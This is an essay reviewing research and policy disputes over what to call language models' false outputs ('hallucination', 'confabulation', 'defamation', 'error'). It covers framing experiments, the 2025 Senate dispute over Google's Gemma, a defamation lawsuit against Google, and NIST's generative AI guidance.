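A factor of 6 means that the data are six times as likely if wording makes no difference as if it does. The probability that wording makes no difference also depends on how plausible that was beforehand. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and one between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. For the case where wording does make a difference, the researchers assumed a spread of possible effects centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the response scale,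 or half a point on a five-point scale.

To check that one sitting could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave the remaining 97 people openly alarming articles about AI, including a passage that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. The table shows the results for seven outcomes, with the two technologies combined.

| Outcome | Human-like versus plain wording | Before versus after the alarming articles |
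|---|---|---|
| Developer's responsibility for harm | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| User's responsibility | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| AI's responsibility | 7.3 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
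| AI's effect on society | 8.2 for no effect | About 147,000 for a change |

The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The alarming articles lowered people's rating of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points, while the ratings rose slightly in every other group. Confidence in safety testing followed the same pattern. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

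Their check does not show that the survey could detect a shift in blame, however, because even the alarming articles produced no measured change in the developer's responsibility. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI from most to least responsible in short scenarios, so someone who blamed the developer slightly less after reading would often have given the same ranking.

The Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect Hou and colleagues assumed. For views of the developer's responsibility after the articles on language models, the factor was 4.9 in favour of no effect. When the researchers halved the assumed effect sizes, it fell to 2.6, which is inconclusive. Small effects are therefore still possible, and the researchers point out that these could build up with repeated exposure.

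Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. Among those given articles on language models, readers of the human-like version increased their use of anthropomorphic language no more than readers of the plain one (a factor of 18 in favor of no difference). So the experiment found no sign, at least within one session, that readers adopted the metaphors they read, which is one plausible way for metaphors to spread from briefing papers.

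### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably what the researchers reworded. Petersen and Almor reworded the description of the incident that their students then judged. Hou and colleagues reworded a passage about AI in general, and their participants then judged unrelated incidents, such as a restaurant chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours. A sentence that casts Dr. A.I. as the culprit could easily affect blame for Dr. A.I.'s advice without affecting blame for anything else.

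The outcome measures also differed. A rating from 1 to 100 can show a small shift that would not change a ranking of three parties. Separate ratings also let a student blame both the AI and the company heavily, whereas a ranking requires placing one below the other.

The samples are harder to compare. Most of Petersen and Almor's students had little experience with AI, while 89 percent of Hou and colleagues' participants had used a chatbot. If experience makes people less willing to blame a machine, this difference could explain why the second experiment found no effect of wording on the AI's responsibility. It cannot explain why the experiment also found no effect on the developer's responsibility, because in the first experiment the wording had more effect on how the more experienced students viewed the company.

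Chance could also explain the difference, since Petersen and Almor had only about 60 students per version. The larger experiment is better evidence that human-like language does little to change people's general opinions of AI in one sitting. It is still unclear whether such language affects blame for a particular incident, which is often what hearings and lawsuits concern.

Earlier work on trust also found little overall effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two drones or two health apps, with one described in human-like language and the other without it. When people chose which product they would trust for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description 51 percent of the time, not significantly different from half. The team included Emily Bender, a prominent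 critic of anthropomorphic language about AI, so the researchers were unlikely to be looking for reasons to dismiss concerns about such language.

Some products were exceptions. In the first of two studies, verbs of thinking, such as "know" or "decide", seemed to raise trust in recommendation systems and personal assistants, with about 56 percent choosing those descriptions. The second study used verbs of thinking for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the preference disappeared. Recommendation systems and assistants still did somewhat better with other human-like descriptions, so the products probably mattered more than the verbs. Knowledge of computers made no difference, which does not support the idea that experience protects people. Many participants wrote that they distrusted both products and had chosen the one that could do less harm.

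A stronger message can change what people believe about AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed 470 people either no video or one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than the others (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale). A second experiment with 604 people replicated this result, and its participants also answered factual questions with a model's help. The videos did not change how often people accepted the model's answers overall, but those who had watched the machine video were less likely to accept an answer that contradicted itself.

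This resembles the finding from research on political metaphors that beliefs shift more easily than policy preferences. The videos also changed much more than the wording. The companion video suggested that models could genuinely connect with people, a claim viewers could accept or reject.

### Names for the system after it fails

The experiments most relevant to failure metaphors test whether people react differently to an error depending on what they think made it. In three studies reported in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) found that people responded more favourably to a system after it failed if it had been described as "AI" rather than "algorithmic". Their explanation is that people expect a learning system to improve and a system with fixed rules to repeat its mistakes. Such an expectation could affect policy, since an official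 who thinks a fault will correct itself has less reason to order a repair.

However, the label came with a description that defined "AI" as a self-learning system and "algorithmic" as a rule-based one, so participants had some reason to expect different behaviour. This makes the result weaker evidence that a change of name alone has an effect.

Human-like language can also make an algorithm's error more damaging to a company. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers forgive a brand more readily for an algorithm's error than for a person's, because they think an algorithm has less of a mind and hold it less responsible. The difference shrinks when the algorithm seems more human. According to McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, attitudes fell as much after mistakes by a humanised algorithm called "Charles" as after mistakes by a person.

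Critics of the word "hallucination" cannot assume that anthropomorphic language protects companies. If the word makes a model seem more human, Petersen and Almor's results suggest that people may blame its maker less, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's suggest that its errors may damage the brand more. Both can be true, because people can resent a brand without holding it responsible.

A company's response can also affect the outcome. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, gave 586 Americans a news story that blamed an airline's chatbot failure on the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then denied responsibility and blamed its customers. Its reputation was better if the news story had also blamed them (3.96 against 3.46 on a seven-point scale). When the airline's denial included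 sympathy for customers, even the story's explicit statement about who was at fault no longer made a difference, and a single metaphor conveys far less than such a statement.

### The missing test of "hallucination"

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared "hallucination" with "error", "fabrication" or "malfunction" and measured support for regulation. Hou and colleagues cite "hallucination" as an example of language that critics find misleading, but the word does not appear in the articles they used that describe language models in human-like terms, and their survey did not ask about regulation.

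Petersen and Almor's experiment doesn't test the effect of failure metaphors, because it varied grammar. "The chatbot hallucinated a court case" and "the chatbot got a court case wrong" both make the chatbot the agent, so the results give no reason to expect readers to respond to them differently. If grammar, rather than word choice, shifts blame, replacing "hallucinated" with "erred" would not shift it to the company. A writer would have to make the company the subject, as in "the company released a chatbot that invents court cases".

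Other studies include either the word or the policy outcome, but not both. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants reacted to a hallucination, a factual error or a biased answer. Comments on the hallucination expressed distrust about twice as often as comments on the factual error (17.5 versus 9.2 percent), but these were different mistakes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the word. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures support for regulation by asking people to choose between pairs of proposals. The proposals differ in purpose, whether governments or technology firms develop them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally, but the study does not vary the name of the failure.

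In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could describe one incident, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, change only the name of the failure, and ask people to choose between remedies such as an accuracy mandate, a disclosure duty, human review and withdrawal from the market. A general question about "more regulation" could miss the effect, since a metaphor could change which remedy people want without changing how much regulation they want. The researchers would also need to tell everyone how the false answer arose. Otherwise people might choose different remedies because they had inferred different facts, such as deliberate deceit from "fabrication" or a broken part from "malfunction".

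By the standard sample-size formula, such a test would need about 600 people for each word to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the 8 points between "beast" and "virus" in the two-policy crime experiment. Detecting a difference half that size would take roughly 2,400 people for each word.

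## "Hallucination" in the US Senate: the dispute over Google's Gemma

A dispute in the US Senate in autumn 2025 offers a rough comparison between "hallucination" and "defamation" as words for the same failure, though no experiment has isolated the effect of "hallucination". A Google executive used "hallucination" to explain a false accusation. A senator rejected the word in favour of "defamation", and the two sides wanted different remedies.

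### The hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee met on 29 October 2025 to discuss whether officials had pressed technology companies to remove content. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, used part of her time to ask Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, about Gemma, a family of language models that developers can download and adapt. Gemma had generated a false claim that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had been accused of child rape. When Blackburn's side asked Gemma whether she had publicly defended him, it generated a "yes" with citations to articles that did not exist.

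Blackburn accused Google of bias against conservatives and asked what training data could have led to such a story. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Erickson replied that "it's well known that LLMs [large language models] will hallucinate". "Well, then you need to shut it down," Blackburn said. She added that the model was "on a bad drug and the bad drug is your input". Erickson said Google worked very hard to mitigate hallucinations, and Blackburn told him it was obviously not working hard enough.

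Critics fear that "hallucination" protects developers from blame, but Blackburn used the word to blame Google, arguing that if Gemma was hallucinating, Google had drugged it. She and Erickson used the word within a few seconds of each other but proposed incompatible remedies. Erickson favored gradual improvement, while Blackburn wanted Gemma shut down immediately. She had not yet mentioned defamation. At the hearing she called the output a falsehood, fake news and fiction.

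### Three letters

Blackburn's letter of 30 October 2025 to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described a second example. Gemma had been asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, and responded with a story about a state trooper during a 1987 campaign. Blackburn wrote that no such accusation or person existed and that the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles. "This is not a harmless 'hallucination,'" she wrote, calling the response "an act of defamation".

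Defamation is a legal wrong rather than a metaphor. It is a false statement, passed to other people, that damages someone's reputation. A successful plaintiff usually wins damages, but Blackburn asked for none. She asked Google whether the answer came from training data, fine-tuning or the way the model runs. She also asked what Google had done about political bias, why its tests and filters had failed, and how it would remove the false material and prevent more. An engineer investigating a hallucination would ask much the same questions, apart from the one about bias. Blackburn ended by repeating her demand that Google shut the model down until it could control it.

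By 3 November, before replying to the senator, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Google said it had built the model for developers and researchers and had never meant it for consumers or factual questions. According to Android Authority, developers could still connect their own software to Gemma.

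Karan Bhatia, another Google vice president, answered Blackburn on 6 November. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* quotes him describing the hallucinations as "technical issues common to large-language models" that affected people across the political spectrum. He wrote that Blackburn could check this by putting another name into the question. He blamed such problems on consumers using small models meant for developers and on questions with a misleading premise.

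Blackburn's second letter, of 19 November 2025, rejected both the explanation and the partial withdrawal. She wrote that developers had already copied Gemma into hundreds of applications, so removing it from one website did not contain it. Her main argument compared Gemma with Gemini, Google's flagship model, which made no false accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that the harm was "neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology" and resulted from Google's choices about design and deployment. This time she told Google to shut down its "AI models" completely, which, read literally, included Gemini.

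| | Google | Blackburn |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the failure | Hallucination; technical issue | Defamation; fabrication |
| Cause | A weakness of all language models, made worse by using a developer's tool for facts | Political bias, and Google's decision to release a model without known safeguards |
| Remedy | Continued mitigation; leave the model to developers | Explanation, filters and removal of the material; shutdown until Google has control |

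### Could Google have prevented the false answer?

Blackburn's argument from Gemini is partly right. Even if pretraining makes such errors likely, a developer can build a system that declines to answer, as Kalai and colleagues argued. Gemini's response shows that Google could make a model handle this question safely, but not that Gemini never invents accusations or that the same safeguards would work in a much smaller model.

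In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, reports that only one version of Gemma gave the false answer. It was the smallest of the newest generation, with one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Blackburn had said that people downloaded the model more than 200 million times, but Castro points out that this figure covers every version. He compares the small model to an actor giving medical advice on television, who can sound convincing without any expertise. Developers use such models because they are fast and run on phones and other cheap hardware. Castro thinks a shutdown would slow innovation without protecting the public.

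Castro's finding weakens both sides' accounts. If larger Gemma models avoided the error, saying that all language models hallucinate explains little. But the larger models may have avoided it because they can store more facts, so the difference does not prove that Google withheld a safeguard. Google still chose to release a small model that would answer questions about a named person's alleged crimes, although even a model that cannot store the facts could learn to decline such questions.

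The evidence for political bias is weaker. Blackburn cited false statements about conservatives, which cannot show that Gemma treated them worse than anyone else. Castro asked the same small model about several Democratic senators and got nearly identical responses. He does not say how many times he tried, but his result fits the explanation for false birthdays: the model had learned what a scandal story looks like without learning facts about the person. This is evidence against deliberate targeting by that model on that question, but it is little evidence about Google's other products.

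### Did the words produce the demands?

Blackburn demanded a shutdown before she called the output defamation, so she did not get the idea from that word. "Hallucinate" came immediately before the demand, and she linked the two with "then". But she seems to have been reacting to Erickson's admission that Google knew about the problem and expected it to continue. Her reply would have made just as much sense if he had said that language models will make false statements. Her second letter supports this reading, because she attacked the claim that such errors were unavoidable but still wrote of "Gemma's harmful hallucinations", without scare quotes.

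The complaint about bias predated the dispute. In June 2024 three other Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, wrote to Pichai about Gemini, in a letter published by Senator Lummis's office (2024). Users had found that Gemini drew racially diverse versions of America's founding fathers and would not say whether Hitler's atrocities or Elon Musk's memes did more harm. The senators used neither "hallucination" nor "defamation", but they made some of the same requests as Blackburn. They asked what decisions had led to the outputs, how Google would change its training, and what a simple disclosure of a model's limits would look like. They also asked Google to put factual accuracy ahead of ideology. Their footnotes included a New York Post headline reporting that the writer Nate Silver had called for a shutdown, though the senators did not call for one.

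The same images came up at the October 2025 hearing, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked Erickson about a Black George Washington. Erickson called it "a mistake" and said Google had taken the product down until it was satisfied with the repair. Google thus paired "mistake" with withdrawal and "hallucination" with mitigation. The choice of word may have influenced the response, but the failures also differed. If Google had tuned the image model towards diversity, as users reported, it could change the tuning, but it had no comparable way to give a very small model reliable knowledge about every public figure. The pairing was also inconsistent, since Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio despite calling its failure a hallucination.

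Like Google, Castro wanted to keep Gemma running and leave it to developers, but he argued for this without using the word "hallucination". Google's position doesn't seem to have come from the word either, since the company had an obvious interest in keeping its models available. Blackburn had campaigned against large technology companies for years, as Axios notes. Each side probably chose a word that suited a position it already held. The choice may still have made agreement harder, because once Blackburn had called the output defamation, she could treat Google's technical explanation as an attempt to "dodge accountability".

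### "Hallucination" in other hearings

A single exchange cannot show how Congress generally uses the word "hallucination." No published study appears to have counted its use in congressional hearings since May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee began a series on AI oversight, or to have recorded which remedies were proposed alongside it.

The closest study is Leach (2026), *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which analysed six of that subcommittee's hearings. Leach objects to "hallucination" because it makes false output look like a rare fluke when it is a necessary product of the technology. She sorted about 15 hours of testimony by theme and did not look for patterns in single words, so this is her own comment on the word and not a finding about senators. Her objection also does not fit the Gemma case, where Erickson used "hallucinate" to say that such errors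 were common and expected.

Leach does show that lawmakers can accept that something is unavoidable. Industry witnesses presented AI development as unstoppable, and Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach attributes such views to the industry's influence, but in one of her examples the senator spoke before the industry witness. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia used the same image at the third. Booker could have heard it from the industry elsewhere, or both men could have been using a cliché.

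The demand for liability has other causes too. In September 2025, a month before Erickson and Blackburn argued about Gemma, parents testified at a hearing about harm from chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley said there that AI companies would not change until they faced juries, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

### Starbuck's lawsuit

Starbuck sued Google for defamation in Delaware on 22 October 2025, a week before the hearing. Blackburn therefore adopted a legal category that Starbuck was already using. He had settled a similar suit against Meta in August and then advised the company on AI bias.

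Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and a guilty plea after a shooting, all of which he says are invented. Google does not contend that any of them are true. Starbuck had complained publicly about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, in December 2023, and he sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

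In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or actual malice. A public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not invoke Section 230, the liability shield for online services. It also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question.

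A general admission that models hallucinate may not be enough to prove actual malice. In an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams explains that the plaintiff argued OpenAI showed actual malice because it marketed its system as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer would probably be false, and the company had warned users about errors. Starbuck alleges that Google had more specific knowledge, because he sent his notices before any of the 22 statements appeared.

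This distinction makes Erickson's admission less risky for Google than it sounds. Proof that Google knows its models make errors would do little to help a public figure in court, but proof that responsible staff knew about a particular falsehood and let it continue could help much more. Whichever word the company uses, the outcome depends on who at Google knew what, and when. It also depends on the law available, and people in Europe have challenged similar statements under data protection law.

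Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on the AI's own output, which included claims that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to distrust the AI's statements about him but trust these ones. Adams allowed the allegations for now because she could not rule them out without evidence. The AI's statements are weak support for them, however, because a language model does not normally have access to a company's user records or its executives' motives, and it can invent an exact number as easily as it can invent a news article.

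Starbuck still has to prove that other people received the statements and that responsible staff at Google acted with actual malice. The court must also consider which warnings users saw. The case was pending in September 2026, when Calvert (2026) discussed it in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Blackburn had set the title's two terms against each other, but they are compatible, because a false statement that arose through "hallucination" may also be defamation in law.

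### Blackburn's bill

In December 2025, a month after her second letter, Blackburn announced a broad AI bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by her office, summarizes the draft. The summary mentions neither hallucination nor defamation and describes no general power to shut models down. Bias is the part of the Gemma complaint that most clearly reached the draft. The summary repeats, almost word for word, a phrase from her first letter to Google about a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", and the remedy it gives is outside audits for political discrimination.

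Other provisions of the draft bill could apply to false accusations, but they have separate origins or much wider purposes. The bill would let federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, a rule taken from an existing executive order. It would let people harmed by AI systems bring product liability claims. It would end Section 230 two years after the bill became law, a proposal from Senator Lindsey Graham, according to Roll Call (2026).

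Blackburn released the bill's text on 18 March 2026. The same day, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 30 years of Section 230. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* of that hearing (2026) describes the Section 230 debate as "endlessly stuck in the mud". In April, her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* quoted a supporter who still called the bill a discussion draft. Blackburn does not appear to have introduced it since.

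## Why a US standards agency chose "confabulation"

Google and Blackburn each had an interest in the word they chose. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, had no product to defend or company to accuse. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), NIST called the same failure "confabulation" and mentioned "hallucination" only as a colloquial equivalent.

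The voluntary guidance, usually called the Generative AI Profile, belongs to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It describes twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. The tags show which remedies NIST connected with confabulation, so the Profile is a better test of the word's influence than a hearing, where speakers improvise.

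### The definition and the footnote

NIST defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term includes output that departs from the user's instructions or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. It also covers invented citations and explanations, such as logical steps towards a wrong answer. In one of NIST's examples, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

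NIST's definition is much broader than the one in the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, which covers only unstable answers. NIST also includes wrong answers that a model repeats every time. A company that tested only for unstable answers would miss part of what NIST wants it to find. The definition therefore affects the remedy, but it would have the same effect if NIST had used the word "hallucination".

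NIST calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because the models imitate the statistical patterns of their training data. Kalai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pretraining. But NIST also puts confabulation under "risk from malfunction" in a footnote on ways to group the twelve risks. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a system that works as designed has not malfunctioned. They also call for different responses, since a malfunction needs repair, while a natural result of the design needs management or a different design.

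Another footnote comes closest to explaining the choice of word. In it, NIST notes that some commenters had objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to machines. The Profile lists a separate risk that people will anthropomorphise AI systems, rely on them too much or become emotionally entangled with them, and one of its suggested actions is to record human images and mentions of human feelings in a product's interface. The objection to "hallucination" was therefore mainly about misplaced trust and had little to do with how to handle false output.

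NIST does not say outright that it chose "confabulation" because of the commenters' objection. The word was already in the April 2024 draft, according to BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) invited comments on that draft on 7 May, so those comments cannot have suggested the word. The objection could have come earlier, however, since NIST had also consulted a public working group and issued requests for information.

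### Eighteen suggested actions

NIST tags 18 actions with "confabulation". The table groups them by what an organisation would do, although a few could go in more than one row.

| Kind of action | Number | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 7 | Set minimum standards for release; compare models on benchmarks; test in real-world conditions; check that a test measures what it should |
| Monitoring and records | 4 | Watch performance after release; look for cases where the model fails; log errors and near misses |
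| Explanation | 2 | Use techniques that relate an output to parts of the input or the model |
| Sourcing | 1 | Check the sources and citations in outputs |
| Disclosure | 1 | Inform users about their interaction with the system before it starts |
| Retraining or withdrawal | 1 | Retrain or retire a model that performs outside set limits |
| Other | 2 | Consult outsiders about new risks; use synthetic data responsibly |
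| Routine human review of outputs | 0 | |

We would expect a different list if the metaphor had produced it. A patient who confabulates fills a gap in memory instead of saying "I don't remember". The obvious responses are to have someone check the story, provide a reliable record, and encourage the patient to admit the gap. NIST recommends human moderation of outputs, but under the risk about how people and AI systems work together. It also recommends fact-checking and checking that a model's source documents are sound, but tags both with "information integrity". The 18 actions do not include rewarding a model for answering "I don't know", the remedy "confabulation" suggests most directly.

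NIST applied its tags loosely, so a missing tag does not prove that the agency considered an action irrelevant to confabulation. For example, the advice on synthetic data has the tag and the advice on fact-checking doesn't, for no obvious reason. But if the metaphor had guided the drafting, the tags would probably match it more closely.

The Profile's history explains the list better. The working group concentrated on four subjects: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. NIST says the suggested actions mainly address these. It also arranged the actions under headings from its January 2023 AI framework, which was not specific to generative AI. An agency that starts from those subjects and headings will recommend a lot of testing and record-keeping for almost any failure.

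Only one of the 18 actions, on monitoring after release, contains "confabulation" in its own text. If NIST replaced the word with "hallucination" there and in all the tags, no organisation would have to do anything differently.

Officials who said "hallucination" have asked for fixes similar to NIST's. Blackburn used the word in both her letters to Google, and she asked why the company's tests and filters had failed and how it would prevent more false answers. NIST recommends tests, filters and records of errors. Blackburn also demanded a shutdown, while NIST more mildly advises organisations to retire models that perform outside limits they set themselves. The comparison is loose, because a senator writing about a false accusation against herself will press harder than an agency writing voluntary guidance. Still, the three Republican senators who wrote to Google in June 2024 wanted a simple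 disclosure of a model's limits and used neither "hallucination" nor "confabulation".

### Two symptoms

The clinical terms describe different faults. A hallucination is a fault of perception. In Scientific American, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater use the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. His eyes are normally reliable, so the dagger is a lapse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the word for a language model can suggest that the system had a grip on reality and then lost it.

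Confabulation is a fault of memory. The patient may see the room clearly but cannot remember what happened yesterday, and makes up a story about it, usually in good faith. This is closer to what happened with Kalai's birthday. Unlike "fabrication", the clinical term also rules out deliberate deceit.

"Confabulation" is as human a metaphor as "hallucination", the word it replaced. Doctors apply it to people, and it implies that the speaker has memories and sincerely believes the story. "Fabrication", which NIST's commenters rejected, is arguably less human, since factories fabricate steel. Both clinical words also imply a departure from a healthy state, which conflicts with NIST's own account, in which false answers come from the same process as true ones.

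Some critics object to "hallucination" out of concern for patients. Maleki and colleagues collected several definitions, including one from a 2023 health publication that calls the term stigmatising to people who experience hallucinations and to AI systems. Concern for patients is reasonable, but people with dementia could make the same complaint about "confabulation".

The main advantage of NIST's word, "confabulation", may be that few people know it. An unfamiliar word has fewer associations, but that advantage would fade if the word caught on.

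### Bullshit, mirage or error

Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed "bullshit" in 2024. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who said bullshitters differ from liars in not caring whether what they say is true. They argue that a language model only produces humanlike text, so it is bullshitting even when the text is true. They hope the word will improve public understanding and make people less likely to see chatbots as human.

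Unlike most of the alternative terms, "bullshit" would suggest a different remedy if people took it literally. If the problem is indifference to truth, lowering the error rate does not fix it, and a regulator might restrict how companies use language models rather than set performance thresholds. But Hicks and his colleagues overstate their case when they write that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. That describes pretraining fairly well, but developers can train models to abstain, and models carry some usable signals of their own uncertainty.

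"Bullshit" is also as human a term as "hallucination". Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who could care about the truth, and the three philosophers qualify their claim with "to the extent that ChatGPT intends to do anything". It is also unclear how the new word would direct blame to developers, since "the chatbot bullshitted" blames the chatbot just as "the chatbot hallucinated" does.

Freire and colleagues report that Mills and Angell prefer "AI mirage" because it draws attention to the false appearance of reliability that users see. The term avoids implying that the machine has a mind. But nobody makes a mirage, and a traveller who walks towards one has made their own mistake, so if "hallucination" excuses developers, "mirage" excuses them more.

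United Nations University recommends "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" or "factual inconsistency" because, it says, these terms focus on the data and the model's design. But NIST's commenters found "fabrication" too human. Critics who agree that "hallucination" sounds too human therefore still disagree about which replacements have the same problem.

A plain word such as "error" avoids most of these problems. In a 2026 article in *First Monday*, Inie, Zukerman and Bender sort human-like descriptions of AI into eight categories, from verbs of thinking to biological metaphors, and suggest replacements. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, they would replace "model mistakes" with "model errors", "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT", and "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation".

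*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) traces the concern back to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he criticised researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they needed to prove. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. The word "error" passes this test because it implies nothing about how the system works.

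The term "error" is too broad. A wrong letter count, a clumsy translation and a program that crashes are all errors, but only some errors look like confident statements of fact, and those need different checks. NIST needed a term for that group. It could have used "confident false output", which is awkward but metaphor-free and close to NIST's own definition.

### Name the company, not just the failure

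Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that "hallucinations" is a single label for faults with little in common. The model may lack the source material it needs, a user may write an unclear prompt, somebody may tamper with the training data, or the model may produce plausible text that nobody has checked. These faults need different remedies from different people. A user can rewrite an unclear prompt, but only the developer can protect the training data. The same objection applies to "confabulation", which NIST defined at least as broadly, and even more to "error".

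Brookings wants statutes to describe what a system does with verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank", and to reserve "decide" for people and institutions. A law should specify which contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, who developed it, on what data, and with what thresholds, rather than state that "AI verifies identity". Likewise, a government buyer who specifies the image conditions and the acceptable error rate gives the supplier more information than one who asks for a system that can "see an apple".

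For false statements, a law in this style might require any company that offers a chatbot to measure how often the chatbot answers a fixed set of questions wrongly, and to publish the result. This requirement would work whatever people called the failure. Brookings also notes that many state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor. Legislators evidently wrote these laws while still talking about AI in human terms, and Brookings expects more precise language to improve results only "at the margin".

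By this standard, NIST changed the less important word. Its suggested actions begin with verbs such as "establish" and "verify" and don't say who should carry them out. NIST lists relevant kinds of work, such as development or deployment, under each group of actions, but leaves organisations to determine which actions apply to them. That is reasonable in voluntary guidance for many kinds of organisation, but a statute written this way would leave unclear who had to do what, whatever it called the failure.

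*A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) asks people to stop talking about generative AI as if it were human and to treat it as a product. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, lawyers at the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also want to change the law. EPIC's model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, would make developers liable for harm from unsafe chatbots. Yet in the same article they write that hallucinations are "not just a bug of LLMs but an inevitability".

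Erickson told the Senate almost the same thing on Google's behalf, but he offered continued mitigation, while EPIC's lawyers want developers to pay for the harm. Neither the word nor the belief that goes with it determined the remedy. The difference is easier to explain by Google selling AI products and EPIC campaigning for stricter rules on them.

### The case for a familiar word

The simplest argument for "hallucination" is that people know what it refers to. NIST itself needed the word to explain "confabulation", and it relied on research that uses the older term. One study it cites is subtitled "Profiling Legal Hallucinations in Large Language Models", but NIST describes the finding as being about "legal confabulations". An official who searched only for "confabulation" would miss many of the studies behind NIST's advice.

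Bender and Inie acknowledge that metaphors are "helpful shortcuts", that technical descriptions may mean little to the average user, and that rewording can feel awkward. But they argue that people learn ways of speaking from one another, so an odd phrase can become normal if enough people keep using it. Freire and colleagues accept human-like terms as shorthand if writers make clear what the terms cover and don't treat a comparison as proof of an ability. Statutes and standards are well suited to such shorthand because they usually define their terms.

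A definition may not be enough, though. In a 2026 conference paper, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that AI terms such as "hallucination" combine a narrow technical meaning with broader everyday associations. They call this "strategic polysemy" in their abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). A speaker could benefit from the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one if challenged. But speakers don't control which meaning an audience hears. When Erickson used "hallucinate" in its technical sense, Blackburn thought of drugs and blamed Google for supplying them.

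There is little evidence that the word does harm. No published experiment appears to have tested it against an alternative, and the largest experiment on human-like descriptions of AI found hardly any effect on people's opinions. Brookings has firmer evidence about product design, citing research showing that realistic voices, named personas and emotional language can increase trust in a system. That research supports regulating chatbots' voices and personas more than it supports regulating the words legislators use.

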